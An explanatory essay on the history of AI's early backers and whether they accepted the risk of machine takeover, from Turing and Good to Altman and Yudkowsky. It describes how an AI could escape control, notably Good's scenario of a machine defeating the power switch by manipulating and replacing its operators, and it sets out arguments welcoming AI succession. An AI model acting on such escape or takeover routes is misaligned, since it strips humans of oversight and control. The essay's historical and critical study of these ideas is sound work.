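# Whether the early backers of advanced AI accepted its risks, and how that history is argued

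## What would it mean for the backers of advanced AI to be committed to its risks?

Since the 1950s, people have argued for building machines that think as well as humans or better, and have found money for the work. The first were mathematicians, followed by futurists and campaigners, then investors and governments. Many of them also said, at the time or later, that such machines might end humanity. People who tell this history disagree about how the backers' enthusiasm related to their fear. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from loose wording, because a backer can be "committed to" a risk in several different ways.

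Sam Altman is the clearest case. In 2015 he was head of Y Combinator, an American firm that funds start-ups. In his two-part blog post *Machine intelligence*, Altman (2015) called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to come but less likely to kill everyone. In June he told an Airbnb conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime. Business Insider reported the remark in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* (2015), and Galef (2015) repeated it in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*. On 11 December, OpenAI (2015) announced its founding, with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs.

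Altman's blog posts are better evidence of what he believed than a quip on a stage. He published them before OpenAI existed, according to the person who reposted them on the forum LessWrong under the title *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts*. Seven people read the drafts, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In the posts, Altman describes how the catastrophe would happen, sets out a plan for regulation, and says that a good outcome "is not the default case". OpenAI began as a non-profit, and its founders wrote of "human-level AI", which they thought could do immense good or immense damage. OpenAI did not state outright that it would try to "directly build safe and beneficial AGI" until its 2018 charter.

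### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Nobody has defined the term much more exactly than that. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, require human performance or better on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and scores AI systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites a 1997 definition from work on international security, which was based on usefulness in industrial and military operations.

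Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts a December 2024 press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could earn its earliest investors about $100 billion. The clause that depended on AGI seems to have lapsed in April 2026. The vagueness of the term "AGI" complicates a history of who backed what. An investor who paid for "AGI" in the sense of very profitable software may not have thought they were funding anything that could overpower humanity.

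Superintelligence, the stronger idea, is an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the standard book on it, and The Independent's *What is superintelligence?* quotes his description of an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Altman's "superhuman machine intelligence" is roughly the same thing. His own posts make it hard to defend him by saying that he feared superintelligence and set out to build only human-level AI. In them, he argued that self-improving software would speed up its own improvement, so that progress might look slow for years and then "all of a sudden go vertical".

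An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The phrase goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which describes the danger as one to "Earth-originating intelligent life" and its potential. The difference in wording matters because someone who counts machines as heirs could regard a world run by them as a success, while someone who cares about human beings in particular might call it a catastrophe. Altman listed the possibility that superhuman AI might become a "descendent of humanity" among the happier outcomes.

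Alignment, finally, is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, though it need not be hostile. In Altman's account, the AI most likely to kill people is as indifferent to them as people washing their hands are to bacteria, and has an unrelated goal that requires the resources people are using. He had learned as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory that programs often meet the goals they are given in ways their programmers did not predict. Bengio and colleagues note that the intentions may be those of a developer, a user, a community or society as a whole, and that these can differ.

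### Wanting, accepting and owing

Suppose a woman with a failing heart valve considers an operation that kills one patient in fifty. She wants the valve mended, but she doesn't want the risk of dying, and she would take the same repair without the danger if it were offered. So wanting an end does not imply wanting the risks that come with it. But if she reads the consent form and signs it, she has chosen the operation knowing its danger, and so has accepted that danger for herself.

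"Committed to the risk" can mean several things, which small changes to the story make clear. If she reads the form and goes home, she has *foreseen* the risk and refused it. If she reads it and signs, she has *accepted* the risk. If nobody told her about the danger, perhaps because no doctor yet knew of it, her *aim in fact brings the risk*, though she has neither foreseen nor accepted it. In that last case, an observer who knows more may correctly say that what she wants will endanger her. It would be a mistake to conclude that she wants to be endangered or is content to be, and it is easy to make the same mistake about a scientist who hoped for thinking machines in 1956.

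Being *answerable* is different again, because it concerns what a person owes to others. A surgeon who never read the research on an anaesthetic may not have foreseen any harm, but may still owe the patient's family an explanation or compensation. Ignorance of a risk is a good defence against the charge of having accepted it, but a much weaker one against the charge of being answerable for it, because people sometimes have a duty to find out.

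Backers can also accept different amounts of risk. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and backers accept only the risk they believe exists. By 2024, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at 10% to 25% and had raised $7.3 billion for Anthropic. A funder who thought the chance was one in a million would have accepted much less risk, even if both had made the same investment.

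### Intended and foreseen effects

Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether it matters that a harm was foreseen but not intended. The debate usually starts from the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's defence of killing in self-defence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine holds that a person may sometimes cause a grave harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. In the stock example, one bomber pilot aims at civilians to break the enemy's morale, while another aims at a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. Many people judge the two pilots differently even if the same number of people die.

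Altman clearly falls on the "foreseen" side of this line. He did not seek the catastrophe, and wrote that humans should fight it. But the doctrine does not excuse every harm that a person foresees without intending. A doctor may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine just because the death would be a side effect. The good must be large enough to justify the harm, and on plausible versions of the doctrine the person must also look for less harmful ways of achieving it. The political philosopher Michael Walzer went further and required people to take on extra risk themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce the harm to others.

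The questions to ask about a backer who saw the danger are what good they expected and what they gave up to reduce it. Altman's second post offers some evidence. He wanted governments to monitor companies' progress, and suggested that beyond some point development should happen only on computers disconnected from any network, with outsiders reviewing parts of the code and a human approving each round of self-improvement. He was not very optimistic that these measures would prevent anything except accidental errors. He did not propose in either post that nobody build advanced AI.

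Defenders of double effect say that a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation foresees the patient's possible death without intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry accepts this but objects that the surgeon does intend to impose a *risk* of death, which is smaller than the risk without surgery and is the means of rescue. Anyone who builds AGI on the ground that careless people would otherwise build it first is in the same position, because they deliberately replace one danger with another they think is smaller. This may be justified if the comparison is right, but the danger they create is then part of the plan rather than a by-product.

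The philosopher Joshua Knobe showed in experiments that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. This bias will incline readers who already dislike the AI industry to describe its risks as chosen, and admirers to describe them as side effects.

### Accepting a risk and imposing it

The heart patient consents to a risk only to herself, whereas extinction would kill everyone. When Altman helped found OpenAI, he could accept a chance of his own death, but he could not consent for seven billion other people. If the work raised the risk of extinction, he and his colleagues were imposing that increase on them.

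Medicine is strict about consent. A doctor's compassion does not override what the patient wants, and an operation that would be admirable with consent can be an assault without it. Road traffic is treated more leniently. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of self-driving cars hints that pedestrians may not have assumed the risk in the way that drivers have. Societies accept this because the risk to any one person is small, nearly everybody gains from roads, and there are licences, speed limits and compulsory insurance. Imposing a risk on strangers is therefore not always wrong, but it needs some justification that they could recognise. Whether the public ever gave anything like consent to advanced AI is a question of historical fact. Insurance cannot help with the risk of extinction, because nobody would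 be left to compensate, so the builders must give any account they owe to others beforehand.

### Three explanations

One explanation for the mix of early enthusiasm and later fear in this history is that the backers contradicted themselves. In the spring of 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer brought up the danger of extinction. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, replied that it was "ironic" that Musk was creating a company in the same field despite these risks, according to TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die*. For this explanation to hold, the same person must have held both views at once, because a group of hopeful people and frightened people can look inconsistent even when no single member is. Altman did hold both views in 2015, but that doesn't settle whether they conflict, since the heart patient also held two such views without confusion.

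Another answer is that the whole thing was an accident. If so, we should find results that nobody sought, such as money that donors gave for one purpose and that ended up serving another, or rivals who each moved for their own reasons and together produced a race that none of them wanted. OpenAI's charter is awkward for this view because it declares that OpenAI would try to build AGI. If OpenAI succeeds, the AGI will not be an accident. But OpenAI also wrote that it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and such a race would be a result it had not sought. It had foreseen the possibility, though, so calling the race an accident does not by itself clear anyone of blame.

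The remaining possibility is that people who had been calm became afraid because they saw new evidence, such as a machine doing what they had thought was decades away. This explanation requires calm statements, then a datable observation, then alarmed statements from the same people, preferably ones that mention the observation. Altman, however, was alarmed before his company existed, and by 2024 Axios was summarising his position as a belief that AI would probably be great, along with a warning. If new evidence changed his mind, it seems to have made him less afraid than he was in 2015.

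Different backers may need different explanations, because a mathematician in 1950, a philanthropist in 2005 and a pension fund in 2025 knew and wanted different things. The explanation may also change over one person's life. Somebody who backed AI in honest ignorance of the danger, then learned of it from new evidence and carried on, has accepted the risk from that point.

The main people and organisations in the story are these, with most of the dates taken from *Timeline of AI safety*:

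- **1950–1965:** scientists who wrote early about machines that might outthink people, among them Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good
- **1988–1999:** futurists such as Hans Moravec, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, and around them the transhumanists, who favour using technology to surpass human biological limits
- **2000:** the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins
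- **2000–2012:** Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, key early funders of work on AI safety
- **2005:** the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford
- **2010:** DeepMind, a London AI company that Google later bought
- **2014:** the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on large-scale risks
- **2015:** OpenAI
- **2016:** Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, which took up AI safety as a focus that year
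- **2019:** Microsoft, as an investor in OpenAI
- **2021:** Anthropic, which Dario and Daniela Amodei started with others who had left OpenAI
- **2023:** xAI, Musk's AI company, and the governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit

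## Did the first AI scientists and their funders know of the danger?

Several of the first scientists to work on machine intelligence said publicly that machines might end up in control. The idea is older than computers. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler argued that people were building their own successors and would one day become the inferior race. He recommended destroying every machine, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about the danger.

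Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, took up Butler's idea in a BBC talk on 15 May 1951. He said that a thinking machine might think better than people do. Even if people could keep it subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, he thought the human species would feel "greatly humbled". He expected this within a thousand years if it happened at all, and called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote". In another talk from about the same time, *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, he argued that machines would soon outstrip human beings because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he said, we should expect them "to take control".

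Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant this passage. Some read it as a joke, and others as satire of intellectuals who feared for their jobs, a group he mentions in the same talk. Either way, he had seen the possibility and spoke of it as something to expect rather than prevent.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He set out his worries in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, which the journal *Science* printed the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His counterexample was an IBM draughts program that used the record of past games to change how it evaluated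 positions. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

Wiener also thought people might understand a machine too late. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold stock before he learned he should have stopped it. A machine that learned from war games when to launch missiles might win on points and destroy the country it was meant to defend. If people cannot interrupt a machine once it has started, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". Researchers now call this problem alignment. He doubted that obedience would solve it, because people want a machine, like a slave, to be both intelligent and subservient, and it cannot be completely both.

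Arthur Samuel of IBM, whom the draughts program could beat, thought Wiener was wrong. He replied in *Science* that September, in a passage reproduced by Today in Science History, that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". Two years later Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". But Samuel had conceded most of what Wiener needed, since Wiener's bottle factory has no will either and ruins its owner by following a badly chosen instruction.

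In the early 1950s, Wiener himself had seen no great harm in computers because he thought them far less complex than the brain, as Samuel (1981) pointed out in comments on one of Wiener's papers from that time. By 1959 Wiener could point to a program that learned. This new evidence seems to have changed his mind, although he had been uneasy for longer. In *Cybernetics* (1948), he wrote that the founders of the subject were in an uncomfortable moral position because they were handing a science with great possibilities for good and evil to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima" (reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*). He did not think they could suppress the new techniques, since other people would develop them instead. This reasoning resembles the later *replacement argument*, that careful people should build AGI before careless ones do.

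### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, the wartime code-breaking centre, where they talked about intelligent machines. In a 1959 paper that IBM issued as a research report, he argued that once a machine could design a better machine, there would be an "explosion", and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He wrote that whether this led to Utopia or the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

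Good was more cheerful in his 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He supposed the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with a human baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with the baby Newton's only slightly more than that. People could educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a better one. He guessed all this would happen in 1978 and thought it would be "cheap at the price". He wanted a single machine under United Nations control, since rival machines might come into conflict. But if America and Russia each built one, he supposed the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together.

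The essay appeared in *The Scientist Speculates* (Good, 1962), an anthology that Good edited. According to the acknowledgements, three prominent AI researchers, Donald Michie, Marvin Minsky and Oliver Selfridge, advised him on the book. The idea was therefore circulating near the centre of the field.

His best-known paper came out three years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began by saying that the "survival of man" depended on building such a machine early. The argument that follows has five steps:

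1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

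The fourth step is open to doubt. Even if a machine can design a better one, the improvements may not continue for long, because each could be harder to find than the last. In 1962 Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and bet against it. The proviso at the end is a bigger problem, because Good expected the machine itself to teach people how to control it. They would have to trust its advice before they could control it. He thought someone would probably build such a machine in the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge quotes this forecast in The Decoder's *The coming technological singularity* and complains that Good did not pursue the most disturbing consequences.

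That is unfair to what Good wrote in 1970. By then he wanted an association to study the matter, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He also explained why switching off the power might not work. The machine could recommend its own operators and suggest paying them well, then replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed or imprisoned. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes his view that a world of unconscious machines, with no people left, would have a value of zero, while societies in which most people had lived in misery had a value below zero.

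In 1998, late in Good's life, a professional society of computer engineers gave him an award and asked for a short biography. Writing in the third person, he said he now suspected that the word "survival" in his most famous sentence should be "extinction". He thought that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings. Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony. James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, obtained a copy from Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, and tells the story in a book excerpt, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

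The reversal therefore rests on one document and one author's report of it. Pendleton's account gives it some support, because she told Barrat that Good had changed his mind before she found the paper. Good gave international competition as his reason and did not mention anything a machine had done. He had once expected American and Russian machines to settle matters at a summit, but had become pessimistic about the rivalry between countries.

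### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

Turing, Wiener and Good wrote as individuals. In June 1972 a group of AI researchers spent five days discussing the dangers together. Michie, who ran the department of machine intelligence at Edinburgh University, proposed the meeting. The Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, provided the money and the venue, Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in Italy. Powell (2023) reconstructed the meeting from archives in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*.

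Ten men formed the official party. The academics were Michie, Cordell Green, Peter Landin, John Alan Robinson and John McCarthy, who had organised the 1956 workshop at which artificial intelligence got its name. Robert Taylor and Daniel Bobrow worked for Xerox, Peter Will for IBM and Takayasu Ito for Mitsubishi Electric. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, came as a "lay assessor". Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, also attended, but William Olson, the villa's director, classed her with the other wives as a "non-conferee", and nobody recorded what she contributed. Olson wrote afterwards that the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

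Michie had first planned a conference on *The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker*. In April 1971 he described its subject as possible threats to man, including unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's view of their own intellects. By the time the group met, the title was *The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research*, and the agenda included benefits. Powell sees the new title as a turn from morality to consequences. A discussion of implications can leave out the question of who owes what to whom, which a discussion of responsibility has to address.

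The papers Michie selected included Good's on the ultraintelligent machine, so anyone who did the reading had met the argument for an intelligence explosion. Green's outline of topics lists the dangers the group identified. People might lose their freedom by transferring decisions to machines, or lose control because they could no longer understand complex systems. Automatic networks might run cities without regard for human values. "Political megalomaniacs" might use machine intelligence, and democracies might become tyrannical with better means of detection, persuasion and coercion. The last danger on the list is cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence.

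The group also thought of remedies. Governments could monitor access to large databases, and researchers could write programs that understood other programs. But the statement they all signed at the end contained no commitments. It said that computing and automation were already having important social consequences, and that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

The historian Margaret Boden wrote that McCarthy refused to go to the meeting at Lake Como, saying that 1972 was "too early to speculate". Powell shows that he did go, so Boden's account is poor evidence of what he said about the meeting. There is better evidence that others questioned the timing. Balfour told Michie that he was unsure the time was right for such an exercise, and Olson reported that members of the group had similar doubts.

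Powell calls the claim that it was too early "disingenuous", since the same men happily speculated about the future for five days. She attributes it partly to threats to their funding. James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, was assessing British AI research, and Michie knew before he finalized the agenda that Lighthill's report would draw money away from work like his. He therefore had an obvious reason to add benefits to a conference about threats.

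This explains the change of agenda better than it explains the decision to wait. Balfour was a banker, and the men from Xerox, IBM and Mitsubishi did not depend on British research grants. Michie had the most to lose, yet he was the one who kept pursuing the subject. After the meeting he asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, although Balfour warned him that the others showed little support for the idea. He then tried to hold another conference in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time.

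Powell's other explanation is faith in the research, and it fits McCarthy well. In the speech he planned for the meeting, McCarthy wrote that AI would help people understand the consequences of different policies. Green likewise suggested that computers might check new policy proposals. Someone who expects the machine to help solve the problems it causes has a reason to build it first and deal with them later. Good had reasoned similarly when he relied on a docile machine to explain how to control it.

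A more innocent explanation is that the machines of 1972 could do little. A robot at Stanford could assemble a car's water pump from two pieces, a gasket and six screws, but could not see them. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) judged that machines were still far from anything like human thought. People could honestly believe that it was too early to act against a takeover. That excuse is weaker for the other dangers on the list. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) wrote that the networks running cities would grow out of ordinary computing, and that city dwellers might come to depend on systems they could no longer understand or control. He suggested auditing computer programs, which could begin before any machine was as clever as a person.

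Joseph Weizenbaum, a computing professor at MIT and the best-known dissenter of the period, was not at the meeting, but Michie included one of his papers in the reading. In that 1972 paper, Weizenbaum complained that the typical essay on computers trusted computer scientists to protect everyone else from harm. His 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, condemned his colleagues for failing to question what they were doing to humanity and called them the "artificial intelligentsia". McCarthy and others replied with hostile reviews. Michie, who believed that reason and technology were on balance forces for good, wrote that a scientist who shared this belief would react against Weizenbaum's "demagogy". Powell points out that the two sides shared several worries, including programs that nobody could understand and the effect of computers on people's image of themselves. But Weizenbaum wanted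 human answers to human problems, while his critics mostly wanted better technology.

### Michie's poll

In 1972 Michie also polled a wider group of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence, and he published some of the results in *Nature* the next year. Most thought that success in the field would enhance human intellectual and cultural life. When asked about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half of those who answered called it "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

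The poll is good evidence that these researchers were familiar with the idea of takeover, and that a large minority or more of those who answered took it seriously. It is harder to say how worried they were. Michie did not explain how he chose the 67 people or report how many of them answered this question. Even if all of them did, each answer counted for about one and a half percentage points. "Substantial" could mean a chance of one in ten or one in two, and the question gave no date. It also did not mention extinction, so some respondents may have imagined a takeover that left people comfortable.

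Michie also did not publish how the answers to the two questions overlapped, so nobody can tell from the published results how many people expected both a richer human culture and a substantial risk of takeover. Any who did would be the clearest cases of scientists who saw a danger and carried on. Later surveys of AI researchers asked for probabilities, which are easier to compare.

### What the funders were buying

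Much of the money for early AI in the United States came from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). ARPA's interest in computing grew out of military command and control. In 1969 Congress told the department to fund only research directly related to a military function, so AI laboratories had to show that their work was useful to the armed forces.

Civilian funders had practical aims too. Machine translation attracted a lot of money, and Michie called language "the graveyard of many well-financed projects". Scientists at NASA used a program that answered questions in English about Moon rocks. NASA was also considering a Mars vehicle that could plan for itself, which would first require ten years of research on machine intelligence.

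In Britain, the Science Research Council published Lighthill's report in 1973. Lighthill wanted to move money from "building robots" to biomedical and industrial uses, and he was especially critical of Michie's research. His doubts were almost the opposite of Good's fears. If the council also suspected that robots would be of little use, it had no particular reason to worry that they would take over.

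Governments again funded AI generously in the 1980s, partly because they feared international competition, which the Serbelloni group had included in its list of dangers. Japan began its Fifth Generation computer project in 1982, and the United States and Britain started large computing programmes the following year.

Funders could easily have heard of the more serious danger. IBM itself had issued Good's 1959 paper. Newspapers reported Wiener's warnings, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces one headline, "Machines That Think Held Evil". *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) told readers of *Fortune* that people had always feared being destroyed by devices they had made. Taylor, who had spent five years at ARPA, sat through the discussions at Villa Serbelloni, but by then he had left for Xerox.

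Some officials probably knew of the idea that AI could be dangerous, but that doesn't show that they considered it when they awarded grants. A memorandum in ARPA's files could still show that they did. The clearest exception is the Rockefeller Foundation, which consulted outside experts and then agreed to support a conference on possible threats to humanity, though it was funding discussion of the machines rather than work to build them.

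### Who accepted the risk?

The clearest case of acceptance is Good, who wrote in 1959 that the machines might exterminate humanity and in 1965 still called for one to be built early. He argued that people would not survive without it, but he was accepting the risk on everyone's behalf. Wiener foresaw the danger and warned against rushing ahead, but he had already helped to found the new science and did not believe that anyone could suppress it. He accepted some risk reluctantly. Samuel knew the argument that the machines were dangerous and rejected it, so he did not accept the danger, though he may still have been answerable for dismissing it too quickly.

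The men at Villa Serbelloni had foreseen a loss of control and went on with their research. It is unclear how much risk each of them accepted, because the published record does not include their individual answers to Michie's questions about takeover. They owed other people some account of what they were doing, and Michie's original title suggests that he knew this. Most of the funders seem to have accepted military, commercial or scientific risks, but there is little sign that they knowingly accepted a risk to human survival.

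It is also uncertain how much this generation contributed to the danger it described. Much of the AI research of the 1970s used explicit rules and logic, an approach that later researchers largely abandoned for neural networks, which learn from examples. Powell notes that many of the harms on the Serbelloni list came about through methods the group had not considered. Good, however, had expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuits.

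## Why did the first campaigners for superintelligence divide over the danger?

Michie and his colleagues studied intelligent machines and worried about some of the implications. From the late 1980s a small circle of transhumanists, mostly in the United States, campaigned for superhuman intelligence. Many of them called themselves Extropians, after the magazine *Extropy*. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Krieger, Forste and colleagues, lists some of the technologies they favoured, including artificial intelligence, space development, "smart drugs" and cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. They had little money, and a founder of the Extropy Institute recalled in the newsletter Roots of Progress that two graduate students had started the institute with none.

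The circle's central idea was the Singularity, the moment when technology produces an intelligence greater than any human's. Vinge (1993) presented it in *Technological Singularity* at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, and named human extinction as one possible result. In September 1998 the Extropians spent two weeks debating the Singularity with Vinge on their mailing list. A surviving selection of posts from Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) begins with the question of whether people could understand posthuman minds at all.

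The people who most wanted superintelligence knew of the danger. They divided over it because they disagreed about whether a much more intelligent mind would also be good, and about how much would be lost if such minds replaced humanity.

### Machines as heirs

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that little of importance would be lost if machines replaced people. In *Mind Children* (1988) he predicted that robots would overtake people within a century and that humans would benefit from their work for a time. Then the robots would leave for space while people, like aged parents, would "silently fade away". He argued that humans already pass on more through culture than through genes, and that machines could carry the culture further than bodies can. People who wanted to go with the robots might copy their minds into machines.

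Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who tried to build artificial brains in Japan and Belgium, was much less calm about the danger. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that humanity would split between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who would fight to stop them, and that the war would kill billions. He said he was torn but ultimately sided with the Cosmists. The prospect of creating such beings filled him with religious awe, and he carried on though he admitted the consequences might be horrible.

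The most prominent recent defender of succession is Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error. He made the case in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, and gave a compact version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025:

1. Humanity has no single government or agreed view of how the world should be run.
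2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI, or to people augmented with it, and that we should prepare for this and may even be proud of it. Musk has said that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, was similarly indifferent to whether humans or AI end up in power.

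The fourth step is doubtful, since the cleverest people rarely run countries. Even if all four steps are true, it follows at most that succession will happen eventually, not that anyone should welcome it or hurry it along. The argument for doing so depends on seeing machines as children.

This picture is appealing because parents do accept that their children will replace them. Robin Hanson, an economist who took part in the 1998 debate, goes further. He says our biological descendants will also drift away from our values, so people who object only to machine descendants may just be favoring their own kind. But human children inherit a capacity for love, boredom and pain, and nothing guarantees that a machine will. An essay on LessWrong, *not the end of all value*, describes the fear that "robotic and soulless" successors would take over the universe and then spend it on something meaningless.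 Good had said much the same in 1970, when he gave a world of unconscious machines a value of zero. Moravec's argument depended on the machines being worthy successors, which he mostly assumed they would be.

A simpler objection is that people would have reason to complain about being displaced, even by wonderful successors. Parents do not normally die because their children have grown up, and nobody asked the other five billion people alive in 1988 whether they wanted to fade away.

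Moravec and de Garis both foresaw the end of human dominance and wanted the machines anyway. Moravec did not really regard this outcome as a harm, so he was endorsing what other people would call the risk. De Garis is among the clearest cases of someone accepting a risk, because he thought the deaths would be terrible and still took the side he expected to cause them.

### Kurzweil and Joy

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor of reading machines and synthesisers, became much better known than either of them. He offered a future in which people would not have to be replaced. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technological progress is exponential, and that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He expected machine intelligence to surpass ours within a few decades and then merge with it. People who became part of the superintelligence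 would share in its success.

Bill Joy was the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998, read part of his next book in draft, and found it disturbing. He responded with an essay in *Wired* magazine in April 2000, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Joy was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter atom by atom) and robotics. Building a nuclear weapon requires rare materials and a large organisation, but he argued that these technologies might one day require only knowledge. Their products could also copy themselves, so one mistake or one malicious person might be enough to cause a disaster.

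Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up some lines of research altogether. He argued for it in a public debate with Kurzweil later that year. "Do we want to make a robotic intelligence that exceeds us?" he asked, according to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, and he again called for checks on dangerous technologies. His best precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons. The parallel is only partial, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them but secretly kept making them. Biological weapons also have little commercial use, whereas a thinking machine might be the most profitable thing ever made.

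Kurzweil acknowledged the dangers and spent a chapter on them in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which put the Singularity at about 2045. He accepted bans on particular uses, but thought a general ban would require a totalitarian state and would drive the research underground, where responsible people could not work on defences. He pointed out that computer viruses had spread for decades without destroying the internet, because defenders had kept up.

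This is a good answer to Joy about many technologies, but it is weak on superintelligence. People who defend computers learn from attacks they survive, and they might not survive an attack by a superintelligence. Kurzweil largely conceded this. He wrote that a greater intelligence would always find a way round a purely technical safeguard, and he hoped that open markets and gradual progress would keep human values in the machines. He had no reliable way to control the danger he foresaw, but he recommended going ahead because he expected the benefits to be larger and the alternatives worse. He too accepted a risk, though a smaller one than de Garis believed in.

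### The plan to hurry

Eliezer Yudkowsky's early views were closer to Moravec's than to Joy's. In November 1996, when he was 17, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web page, *Staring into the Singularity*, that gave an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He explained this enthusiasm in *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008). He had built his own moral code by thinking hard, so he thought intelligence produced morality and decided that superintelligence must bring "supermorality".

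In 1997 he turned this into what he considered a proof. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008) reconstructs it roughly as follows. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility can't affect what we should do. We should therefore act as if life has a meaning. Humans have failed to discover what it is, so we need a superintelligence to find out. If someone objects that the machine might wipe out humanity, then either wiping out humanity is right, or nothing is right and the objection has no force.

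Yudkowsky's argument is sound for the cases he considered. If *p* is the chance that life has a meaning, the expected gain from building the machine is *p* times the gain in that case, plus (1 − *p*) times zero. But he left out the possibility that human lives matter a great deal and the machine doesn't care about them. Building it would then be a catastrophe, and that loss has to be counted in the sum. He missed this because he assumed that anything truly right would compel every sufficiently intelligent mind to do it.

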